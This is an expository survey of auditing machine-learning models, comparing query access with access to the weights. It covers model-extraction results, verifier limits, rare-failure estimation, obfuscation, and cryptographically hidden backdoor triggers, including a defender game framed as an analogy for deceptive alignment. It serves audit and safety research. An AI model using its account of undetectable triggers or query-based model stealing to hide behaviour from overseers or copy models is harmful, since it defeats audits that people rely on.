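The tool approves everyone whose score is at least 0. The auditor knows it is linear, but doesn't know the 20 weights or the constant b.

If the tool returns only "approve" or "reject", the active-learning bound that Yan and Zhang cite is on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries, or about 130 for 99% accuracy. A rough count gives the same number, since narrowing each of the 20 weights to a hundredth of its range takes log₂100, or about 6.6, yes/no answers. Even then, the auditor can't know the scale of the scores, because doubling every weight and b leaves all the decisions unchanged.

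If the tool returns the score, each answer is a linear equation in 21 unknowns, so 21 suitable queries determine them exactly. The gradient lists how fast the score changes with each feature, and for a linear tool it is the list of weights. A single query that returns both the score and the gradient therefore reveals the whole model.

Rounding makes scores less useful. If the tool rounds to the nearest 0.01, a weight calculated from the difference between two scores can be off by up to 0.01. The auditor can reduce this error for income by comparing applicants with very different incomes. But a yes/no feature such as sex can only change from 0 to 1, so a small weight on it could look like zero.

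The savings also depend on the tool being linear. The auditor can test this by predicting a 22nd score and checking it, but one correct prediction doesn't rule out a secret exception on another input. If the filter with one secret combination gives every other input a score of 1, those scores give the auditor no more information than the answer "safe" would.

### Explanations as answers

Companies sometimes explain a decision to the person it affects. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) treat such an explanation as part of the answer to a query and ask how many fewer queries the auditor then needs. They audit for feature sensitivity, which means checking whether changing only one chosen feature can ever change the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can query random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature. If 1% of all such pairs get different decisions,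 a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one pair with different decisions.

A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. For a linear tool, a flat boundary separates approved from rejected applicants, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular to the boundary, in the direction of the weights. Suppose a rejected applicant's counterfactual has an income 3 units higher and debts 4 units lower, with everything else unchanged. The weights on income and debt are then in the ratio 3 to −4, and every other weight, including the one on sex, is zero, so one query is enough to settle the audit. Because the counterfactual also lies on the boundary, the auditor knows the complete decision rule.

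| Answer to each query | Queries for 20 features | What the auditor then knows |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | About 130, ignoring constants | A rule that is right about 99% of applicants |
| Score | 21 | All the weights and b |
| Score and gradient | 1 | All the weights and b |
| Decision and nearest counterfactual | 1 | The exact decision rule, but not the scale of the scores |

This requires the nearest point among all possible inputs, whether or not it describes a realistic applicant. A company might prefer explanations that mention only things the applicant can change. Such explanations would never alter the applicant's sex, however much weight the tool gave it, so the auditor could learn nothing from them about how the tool uses sex.

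Other explanations save fewer queries. An anchor is a region around the input in which all, or nearly all, inputs get the same decision. Yadav and colleagues show that in the worst case, when the region extends only away from the boundary, anchors give their method no advantage over decisions alone. More typical anchors did help in their experiments. On a set of income records, the auditor reached a lower error with less than half as many queries.

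For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of questions that led to the verdict. If the chosen feature appears on the path, the auditor stops and reports that the tree is sensitive to it. Otherwise the auditor changes one of the answers on the path to explore a new branch. In the worst case, this takes a number of queries proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. In practice, for a tree of 1,158 nodes trained on the income records, the auditor needed an average of 10 queries to find that the tree used gender, compared with 160 for random testing. For a tree of 1,030 nodes that predicted credit defaults, the averages were 54 and 905.

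All the trees in these experiments used the chosen feature. If a tree doesn't, the auditor has to see every path before ruling the feature out, so the method saves queries mainly when there is a sensitivity to find. The stopping rule can also raise a false alarm, because a tree may test the feature and then reach the same decision whatever the result. To confirm a sensitivity, the auditor still needs a pair of inputs with different decisions.

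The results assume truthful explanations, and checking them can take more queries than they save. Confirming an anchor's claimed accuracy to within Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples. Without any explanations, an auditor can query random pairs and find a sensitivity that affects a fraction Δ of pairs with only about 1/Δ queries.

### Probabilities instead of sampled words

A chatbot usually shows only the tokens it sampled, not their probabilities. Access to the probabilities can make it much easier for an auditor to check that a company has deployed the model it submitted for testing.

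*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies how many queries it takes to estimate the total variation distance between two models. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of replies. If it is 0.02, for example, the two models' rates of harmful replies can differ by at most 2 percentage points.

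Let n be the length of a reply in tokens, K the largest number of tokens that can come next at any point, and ε the margin of error. An auditor who can submit any beginning of a reply and see one sampled next token needs at most about n²K/ε² queries, leaving out constants and logarithms. An auditor who sees all the next-token probabilities needs about n/ε², and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For replies of 100 tokens, with K = 20 and ε = 0.1, the first auditor needs at most about 20 million queries and the second about 10,000. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because any method that relies on sampled tokens needs at least about nK/ε² queries, or 200,000 here. Nobody knows whether the remaining factor of n is also necessary.

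Real systems often return slightly different probabilities for the same query, for example because they process it together with other users' requests. If σ is the typical relative error, about (n + n²σ²)/ε² queries are enough. In the example, a 10% error would only double the number of queries, to 20,000.

The same weights can also produce measurably different distributions under different software, so a nonzero distance doesn't prove that the company swapped the model. A distance near zero doesn't fully rule out a swap, because two models may behave alike on one prompt and differ on a trigger.

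### When queries can rebuild a neural network

If an auditor can reconstruct a model from its answers, black-box access reveals as much about the model's behaviour as the weights would, and the only difference is computing time. This is true of the linear tool. The next step up in complexity is a neural network with one hidden layer. Each of its k hidden units calculates a linear score and outputs that score if it is positive and 0 otherwise (a ReLU). The network then adds or subtracts these outputs.

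Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) prove in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* that an auditor can learn any network of this kind from queries that return its exact numerical outputs. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in d, k, the size of the weights and 1/ε, where ε is now the average squared error on inputs from a Gaussian distribution.

The auditor gets a network that behaves similarly on average, but its hidden units may differ from the original's. No fixed number of queries can recover all the weights of every network of this type, since some units may be almost identical. Earlier methods recover the exact weights if, for instance, no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'. This condition can't hold when there are more hidden units than inputs. The reconstruction is therefore good evidence about the network's behavior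 but weak evidence about its internal workings.

A network with low average error can also still fail on rare inputs. Chen, Klivans and Meka describe a network with three hidden units and one input that outputs 0 everywhere except for a bump on a tiny interval of width δ. Finding the interval takes on the order of 1/δ queries, and gradients don't help because they are also 0 outside it. This is consistent with the theorem because a small bump barely affects the average error, and a bump tall enough to affect it substantially needs large weights, for which the theorem allows more queries.

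Learning such networks from random examples seems much harder. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is infeasible under a cryptographic assumption if the outputs contain a little random noise. The query theorem concerns noise-free outputs, so the two results aren't exactly comparable.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) show in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that, under either of two standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn every ReLU network above a certain constant depth from queries. This holds even if the method sees the exact output for any input it chooses and only has to be approximately right on average. The hard networks compute functions that look random to anyone without a secret key. Providing gradients as well would not change this, because an auditor can usually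 estimate the gradient of a network with d inputs from d + 1 precise outputs. Gradients therefore reduce the number of queries needed by a factor of about d at most.

An auditor with the weights already has the description that no query method could feasibly find. As with the earlier cryptographic examples, though, a trained network may be easier to learn from queries. The "two hidden layers" in the paper's title refer to a separate result about learning from random examples. As of 2022, it was not known how deep a network must be before queries fail.

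Researchers have recently begun to study query learning for attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a text. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) describes itself as the first work to prove guarantees for learning attention from queries alone. According to *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), on the order of d² queries are enough to recover the parameters of a single attention head. Large language models have many layers, each with many heads, so this result is still far from a guarantee for a deployed system.

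### Language models with low rank

Another approach makes an assumption about the model's outputs and none about its architecture. The outputs form a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The table has rank r if every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows. In that case, r numbers are enough to record everything about the text so far that affects what comes next.

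L* used a similar table, in which conversations with identical rows counted as the same state. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) generalises L* to rows that are combinations of other rows. It shows that an auditor can learn any low-rank model in polynomial time if queries return exact probabilities. When queries return only randomly sampled continuations, the method needs an extra condition on the model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) removes that condition. Samples are therefore enough to learn these models in polynomial time, though probabilities may save the auditor many queries.

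The auditor must be able to choose how the sequences begin. Suppose a model writes 40 random bits and then a final bit, which usually shows whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even but is sometimes wrong. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the positions from random samples when the sequences are long. An auditor who chooses the 40 bits can find them by putting a single 1 in each position in turn and repeating each query a few times to average out the errors.

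Both guarantees are measured in total variation distance over whole texts, including their beginnings. The learned copy therefore has to be accurate on text the model tends to produce, but it can be completely wrong after a beginning the model would almost never write. For example, a combination lock with 41 states has low rank, and these methods can learn it to high accuracy without ever finding the combination.

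Real language models don't fit the assumption exactly, but something similar seems to hold for their logits, which are essentially the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built tables of logits from up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations for several small open models. They measured how quickly each table's singular values shrink, which determines how well a table of low rank can approximate it. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α). If α is above 1/2, the rank needed for a given relative error stays bounded as the table grows, but if α is below 1/2, it grows in proportion to the table.

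For most of the trained models, α was only slightly above 1/2, on the favourable side of the threshold. It was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and 0.374 for a smaller OLMo model before training, so the low-rank structure seems to come from training. But nobody can measure the full table, because it is exponentially large.

In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove that an auditor who can query logits can learn any model that is close enough to low logit rank on average. Under standard assumptions, random samples alone are not enough, even if the logit rank is only 2. They also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on a small story-writing model. The copy, which had rank 4,000, wrote readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

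The theorem does not yet cover the models Golowich and colleagues measured, as they acknowledge. A higher rank approximates the logits better, but it also increases the factor by which the remaining error can grow in the final copy. The guarantee is useful only if the approximation error falls at least as fast as 1/d^C, where d is now the rank and C is a sufficiently large constant. For OLMo2-1b, the error fell only as about 1/d^0.1, so halving it would take about 1,000 times the rank. The result suggests that logits reveal a lot about a language model, but auditors cannot yet use it to claim that query access is as good as weight access.

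### Why companies restrict these answers

Anything that helps an auditor reconstruct a model also helps a competitor copy it. Liu and Moitra recount that in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the weight matrix of a production language model's last layer through the model's interface. Chen, Klivans and Meka write that attackers could use a reconstructed model to learn sensitive information about its training data or to find inputs that fool it.

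Some researchers suggest that companies might protect their models by adding noise to answers, and could use lower bounds on query complexity to decide how many queries to allow each user. The noise and the query limits would also hinder auditors. In the example of comparing two models' replies, noise as large as the probabilities (σ = 1) would raise the number of queries from 10,000 to about a million. A company could avoid this by giving the auditor a separate interface without the noise or the limits.

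## What the full weights make possible and what it costs to compute

An auditor who holds the weights can run their own copy of the model on any input they would have sent to the company, and they get the scores, the gradients and every activation along with the output. An audit that works with a million queries therefore also works with the weights, though the auditor has to run the model a million times. By this simulation argument, the weights always give an auditor at least as much information about f as queries do.

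The argument assumes that the auditor has the hardware to run the model and that the auditor's copy matches the deployed version. The weights don't include the requests that real users send, or any filters deployed around the model, so an auditor who wants to know the failure rate in use still needs a sample of real requests.

The impossibility results for queries don't apply to an auditor who has the weights. In the password argument, the auditor can't distinguish a flawed filter from a flawless one by querying them. But two filters of the same design that behave differently on any input must have different weights. Given enough time, an auditor could run the model on every possible input and settle every question about f. For a filter with 100 features, though, this would take 40 billion years at a trillion runs a second, so the auditor needs a faster method.

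### Models that are easy to search

Suppose a lending tool is a decision tree with 1,000 leaves, and the auditor has the whole tree. To find out whether it ever rejects anyone, the auditor looks for a leaf marked "reject". The path to that leaf describes the applicants it rejects. The auditor can also calculate the exact share of all possible inputs that the tree rejects by adding up the shares covered by the "reject" leaves. For example, a leaf that comes after ten different yes/no questions covers one input in 1,024.

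A linear classifier is just as easy to search. The highest possible score comes from answering "yes" to every feature with a positive weight and "no" to all the others. If even that score is below the threshold, the tool rejects everyone.

Other questions can be harder, even for simple models. Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared types of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). In the table, a question is "easy" if a polynomial-time algorithm exists for it, and "hard" if such an algorithm would also solve a large family of famous problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

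| Question about a model with yes/no features | Decision tree | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to reverse a decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, whatever the others are? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| How many inputs does the model approve? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Researchers who study the internals of networks often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces some behaviour by itself. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in 2024 that many versions of this search are also intractable in the worst case, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't make them tractable.

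### Why neural networks are hard to search

An auditor's basic question about a network is whether any input in some range causes a given output. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a Sudoku. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

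The NP-complete problem 3-SAT shows where the difficulty comes from. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition looks like "A or B or not C". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that each encode a 3-SAT problem.

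One such network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and has one hidden unit for each condition. For "A or B or not C", the unit outputs C − A − B if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is then 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of the units' outputs, so it is 1 only if every condition holds.

The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. To rule these out, the network has two more hidden units for each variable, which together give 0 if the variable is 0 or 1 and a positive number if it is in between. A second output adds up these numbers. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output reach 1 while the second is 0. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 conditions needs only one hidden layer of 600 units.

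### How large a network verifiers can handle

Programs called neural network verifiers often answer such questions anyway. Suppose a network's input x lies between −1 and 1. One hidden unit outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, another outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two. The auditor wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

Each unit outputs at most 1, so the simplest upper bound on the total is 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. The verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0, and if x is negative, the first unit does. The total is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim. But each split can double the number of cases, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of units. Better verifiers calculate tighter bounds, which make many of the splits unnecessary.

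In the main track of the 2026 competition, 13 tools tried to answer 3,373 questions within time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Its developers had built it in only two months, using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Most of these questions were much narrower than whether a model ever fails. A typical one was whether an image classifier gives a particular picture the same label if every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but the benchmark devoted to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000. One benchmark did cover every possible state of a control system, but its networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and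 two to six inputs. A verifier may therefore be able to certify a small filter, but these results come nowhere near showing that it could certify a language model with billions of parameters.

The best tool, α,β-CROWN, can fail to reach an answer even on networks that researchers have trained to be easy to certify. On six image classifiers of this kind, it left 2,994 of 60,000 questions undecided after 1,000 seconds on each question. For one of the six classifiers, it left 14% undecided.

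Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or missing a counterexample, compared with one from the winner. They hope eventually to require a proof from any tool that reports "no counterexample". Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real network rounds its numbers, so an input very close to a decision boundary could fail in practice even though a proof has ruled that failure out.

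### Answering equivalence queries with a network's internal states

The learning algorithm L* needs someone to answer its equivalence queries. Marzouk (2020) notes in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that comparing two finite automata takes only polynomial time. But the auditor has to compare an automaton with a network, which is much harder. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) found a way to do this approximately in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*.

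A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, after each symbol. After the last symbol, the networks in the experiments accept or reject the sequence. The method answers a membership query by running the network on the sequence. When L* proposes an automaton, the method searches for a counterexample.

1. It divides the space of possible network states into regions and treats each region as a single state of a second, rougher automaton. At first there is only one region.
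2. It explores the network and the proposed automaton side by side, starting with the shortest sequences. If they classify a sequence differently, that sequence is a counterexample.
3. It may find two sequences that lead to the same region of the network but to different states of the proposed automaton. The automaton must then treat the two differently after some continuation, so the method adds that continuation to both and runs the network on them. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either one, the method has found a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the region was too large, so the method splits it and starts exploring again.
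4. If the exploration ends without a conflict, the answer is "yes".

Every counterexample is real because the method checks it on the network. A "yes" is less reliable, since the method follows only one of the many network states in each region. Weiss and colleagues tested the method on 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. It recovered exactly the intended language in 36 cases, but in one case it accepted an automaton with only two states that matched the network poorly.

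The method was much better than random testing at finding counterexamples. One network trained to recognise balanced parentheses was right on all of its roughly 44,600 training examples. In 400 seconds, random testing found only two counterexamples to the automata that L* proposed, and the final automaton was correct only for parentheses nested up to two deep. The method found ten counterexamples, each within 11 seconds, and reached a depth of eight. One of the ten was an unbalanced sequence that the network wrongly accepts.

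Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored perfectly on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. The method soon found that the network also accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. In 400 seconds, random testing found no counterexample beyond one the researchers had supplied at the start. However, the method never produced a good description of this network. The last automaton it produced had 134 states and was little better than guessing on the training examples.

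The method uses the network's states but never looks at the weights themselves, so grey-box access to the activations would be enough for it.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, extended the method to transformers. A transformer has no state that it updates after each symbol, so they used the activations just before the final output instead. They trained three single-layer transformers on each of seven simple languages. For five of the languages, the method returned exactly the intended automaton for all three networks, in at most 0.3 seconds.

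That could mislead an auditor, though. One of the five languages describes movements along a row of three squares. The three networks for this language were trained on sequences of 32 symbols, and near the end of sequences of 100 symbols they were right only 95% of the time. The method still recovered the automaton they were supposed to learn and accepted it as a correct description of all three networks, missing their mistakes on long inputs.

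### What a fast solver for NP problems would add

If the auditor holds the weights, finding a counterexample to a proposed description is an NP problem, because the auditor can check any counterexample by running the model. An NP oracle, an imaginary device that instantly solves any problem in NP, could therefore find a counterexample if one exists. Nader Bshouty and colleagues proved in 1996, in *Oracles and Queries That Are Sufficient for Exact Learning*, that a learner with an NP oracle and equivalence queries can learn any Boolean circuit exactly in polynomial time on average. Boolean circuits are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and they can represent any neural network that works with rounded numbers.

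As with automata, the majority vote of all remaining candidates can be too complicated to propose. With the NP oracle, the learner can instead draw a random sample of the circuits that fit the answers so far and propose the sample's majority vote. This vote is a larger circuit than the target but still has polynomial size, and a counterexample to it rules out a good share of the candidates.

Bshouty and colleagues also proved that an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that solves any NP problem in one step, makes learning from membership queries efficient for every class where the only obstacle is computing time. The device would not help an auditor who can only query the filter that has one secret combination, because the answers contain too little information. An auditor with the weights could give the device the filter itself and ask for an input on which it fails. No such device exists,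 but a verifier can answer the same question for the networks it can handle.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

An auditor who can't prove that a failure never happens may be able to estimate its probability from the model's internals. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tests this on small transformers. Wu and Hilton gave the models random inputs, such as strings of Python code, and estimated how often the model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured using 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually produce no examples of the event.

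Two of the methods use gradients to search for inputs that produce the token, then correct for oversampling those inputs. A third records the model's final activations on random inputs, splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones, but the result is accurate only if the two parts are independent. All three methods gave better estimates than plain sampling, and the two search methods gave the best.

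*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested the search methods, with less favourable results. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust all estimates before scoring them, but a real auditor wouldn't know those probabilities. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that moves towards the rare event in stages, as Eshra and colleagues' method does, but using activations instead of prompts. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. An auditor mainly worried about missing a catastrophe might still prefer the recombination method because it errs on the high side.

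ARC hopes to go much further by using the network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that happens only if three conditions hold at once. Suppose each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of failure is then 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing such a failure would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities. This calculation is valid only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

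ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time. The explanation might be as unreadable to people as the weights are. ARC proposes building it up during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. If that is the only practical way to find the explanation, an auditor who receives just the finished weights may be unable to find it.

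So far, the strongest results are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running it. They start from a bell-curve distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, tracking the averages, the correlations and some measures of how far the distribution has moved from a bell curve. They prove that, for networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, this can be about n times faster than sampling when high accuracy is needed.

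In experiments with 256 units per layer, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They also estimated the probabilities of rare events in four-layer networks, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%. The method beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million.

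ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes this as an early step towards handling any trained network. Trained networks are much harder, even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* includes small networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 parameters, ARC worked out from the weights that the error rate was about 1 in 13,000. Measuring that rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of samples. For one with 32 parameters, working from the weights was about as efficient as sampling. For one with 432 parameters, ARC could explain what several of the 16 hidden units did but could not match sampling, and it posed the problem as a public challenge.

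For now, an auditor who has a language model's weights would do better to use methods that still run the model, such as the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues.

### Reading the secret off the filter

The weights can save nearly all the work for the filter with one secret combination. Suppose the combination has 17 features set to "yes" and 23 set to "no", and the filter is a network with a single hidden unit. The unit gives a weight of +1 to each feature that should be "yes" and −1 to each that should be "no", adds up the weights of the features that are "yes" in the input, and subtracts 16. It outputs the result if positive and 0 otherwise. The filter's verdict is 1 minus this output, where 1 means safe and 0 means failure.

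On the secret combination, the weights add up to 17, so the unit outputs 1 and the filter fails. Every feature that differs from the combination lowers the sum by 1, so on any other input the unit outputs 0 and the filter is safe. The auditor can read the combination from the signs of the 40 weights and use the same calculation to prove that the filter fails on no other input. Doing this with queries alone could take 1.1 trillion attempts.

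This works because the filter stores its secret in plain view, which somebody who wanted to hide the failure would take care to avoid.

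## When readable weights still hide behaviour

Many different networks compute the same function, and some are much harder to read than others. An auditor with the weights can always do at least as much as one with only query access, but whether the weights always let an auditor with limited computing time do more is a question about program obfuscation.

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the code. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) gives a strict definition. The new program must have the same output as the old one on every input, be at most polynomially larger, and be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an efficient algorithm can work out from the code, an efficient algorithm can also work out from queries. If a company could obfuscate every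 model this way, an efficient auditor could learn no more from white-box access than from black-box access.

### Code that always gives something away

Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses two programs. Program C is a password checker that outputs a secret string β if its input is the secret password α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program's code as input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

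An auditor who has the code of both programs, even obfuscated code, can feed C to D and get a 1. If somebody swaps C for a program that always outputs 0, D outputs 0, so the auditor notices. An auditor with only queries has no code to feed to D, and could notice the swap only by guessing a secret. With 40-bit secrets, each guess has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of being right. The rest of the proof combines C and D into a single program and handles the fact that the obfuscated C may be too long for D to read.

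A stronger result holds if one-way functions exist. There is then a family of programs whose original source code anyone can efficiently recover from the code of any equivalent program. But an auditor who can only query such a program can't tell a particular bit of information about its original code from a coin flip. If factoring is hard, the family can consist of constant-depth threshold circuits, the simple neural networks that Angluin and Kharitonov showed to be hard to learn.

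A family like this has to be hard to learn, because an auditor who could learn it exactly from queries wouldn't need the company's code.

Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", so it is weak evidence about a typical model. But having the code is also an advantage for functions that aren't contrived. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, show that if a weaker kind of obfuscation exists, virtual black boxes are impossible for every family of pseudorandom functions, provided the person reading the code may also have some extra information about the family.

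An auditor often wants a yes/no answer about behaviour, such as whether a model ever fails. Barak and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist and the auditor may assume that the program comes from a particular family, an efficient algorithm can decide some such questions from any code for the function, but no efficient algorithm can decide them from queries alone. They leave open whether this is also true without the assumption about the family.

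### Code that conceals how it works

The weaker kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. With unlimited computing time, an obfuscator can easily achieve this by replacing each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that computes the same function. Efficient versions long depended on new assumptions, several of which cryptographers broke. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) constructs one that is secure if four well-studied problems are hard enough.

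Suppose two lending tools make the same decision on every application, but one of them estimates the applicant's ethnicity and then discards the estimate. An auditor might see this in ordinary code. After indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient auditor can tell which tool they have, so reading the code helps no more with this question than queries would.

The definition gives no direct guarantee about programs that behave differently, such as a flawless filter and one that fails on a single input. However, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, models can contain triggers that no efficient inspection finds. This is a more serious problem for auditors than the NP-hardness of verification, which only means that some networks are hard to search.

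### A game about one input

An auditor who can't clear a model may still be able to guard it while it runs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has the full model and one particular input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some hypothesis class.
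2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and picks an altered function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but it may differ on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f\* with the trigger. The defender says which it was.

The defender can also draw random inputs from D and see the function's outputs on them, but cannot compare f with f\*. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender who guesses wins half the time, and a class is defendable to the extent that some method does better than guessing against every attacker.

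The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would win easily. They could take two functions that differ on one input, use that input as the trigger, and call either function the original.

The attacker has to commit to f before the trigger x\* is drawn at random, and this order matters too. Suppose instead that the attacker could choose f after seeing x\*, from a class of filters that each fail on exactly one input. They could pick an f that fails only on x\* and an f\* that fails only on some other random input. In both cases the defender would receive a filter that fails on one random input, along with an unrelated random input. No method could do better than a coin flip, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

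### The voting detector

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win almost always if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The defender can guarantee a winning probability of at least 1 − 15dε, and against some attackers no method can exceed 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless these bounds fall below one half.

The proof of this uses a detector that tries to predict the original function's output on the suspicious input. The detector draws a random sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the model it was given, learns a classifier from them and applies that classifier to the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the model's own output, it flags the input.

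Suppose a lending tool is a linear classifier on 40 numerical features, so that d = 41, and an alteration affects at most one application in a million. Each sample has 200,000 applications and at least an 80% chance of containing no altered ones, in which case the model's labels on it match the original's. The trigger is a random application, so a classifier learned from such a sample gets it wrong at most about once in 5,000 times. With 2,000 votes, the chance that a quarter or more come from samples containing altered applications is at most exp(−2,000/200), or about 0.005%. The defender therefore wins more than 99.9% of the time.

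This takes 400 million runs of the tool, which is feasible for a tool this small. The detector doesn't use the weights, so an auditor with query access and a supply of realistic applications could run it too.

A winning rate of 99.9% is less impressive in deployment, however, where triggers appear in fewer than half of the inputs. The proof allows up to about 410 false alarms in a million ordinary applications, and on average at most one of those applications would have a decision that somebody had altered. A flag is therefore a reason for a person to look at the application, but weak evidence that anyone tampered with the tool.

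The guarantee is much weaker for large networks. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee is better than chance only if the alteration affects fewer than one input in 30 billion, and the detector would have to train a new network for every vote. Networks usually learn from fewer examples than the VC dimension suggests, so the detector might do better than its guarantee. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that draws a single random function from those close to the given one and checks whether the two agree on the input. Its guarantee is only slightly weaker, and they think approximations of it that need little compute are more likely to be practical.

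### Defence in a realistic amount of time

The learning method in the theorem takes exponential time in general. If a class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable for small enough ε.

A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in the random oracle model, an idealisation in which all programs can query the same truly random function. Christiano and colleagues take a class in which every member uses a different part of that random function. No efficient algorithm can learn this class. But any two members disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find another member f\* close to the original f, and the defender wins by always answering "original".

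That win is rather trivial, so the paper also lets each function store one exception. The attacker can now alter a single input, and the defender reads the code to check whether the given input is the stored exception. Without the idealisation, the paper only conjectures that an efficiently computable class of this kind exists.

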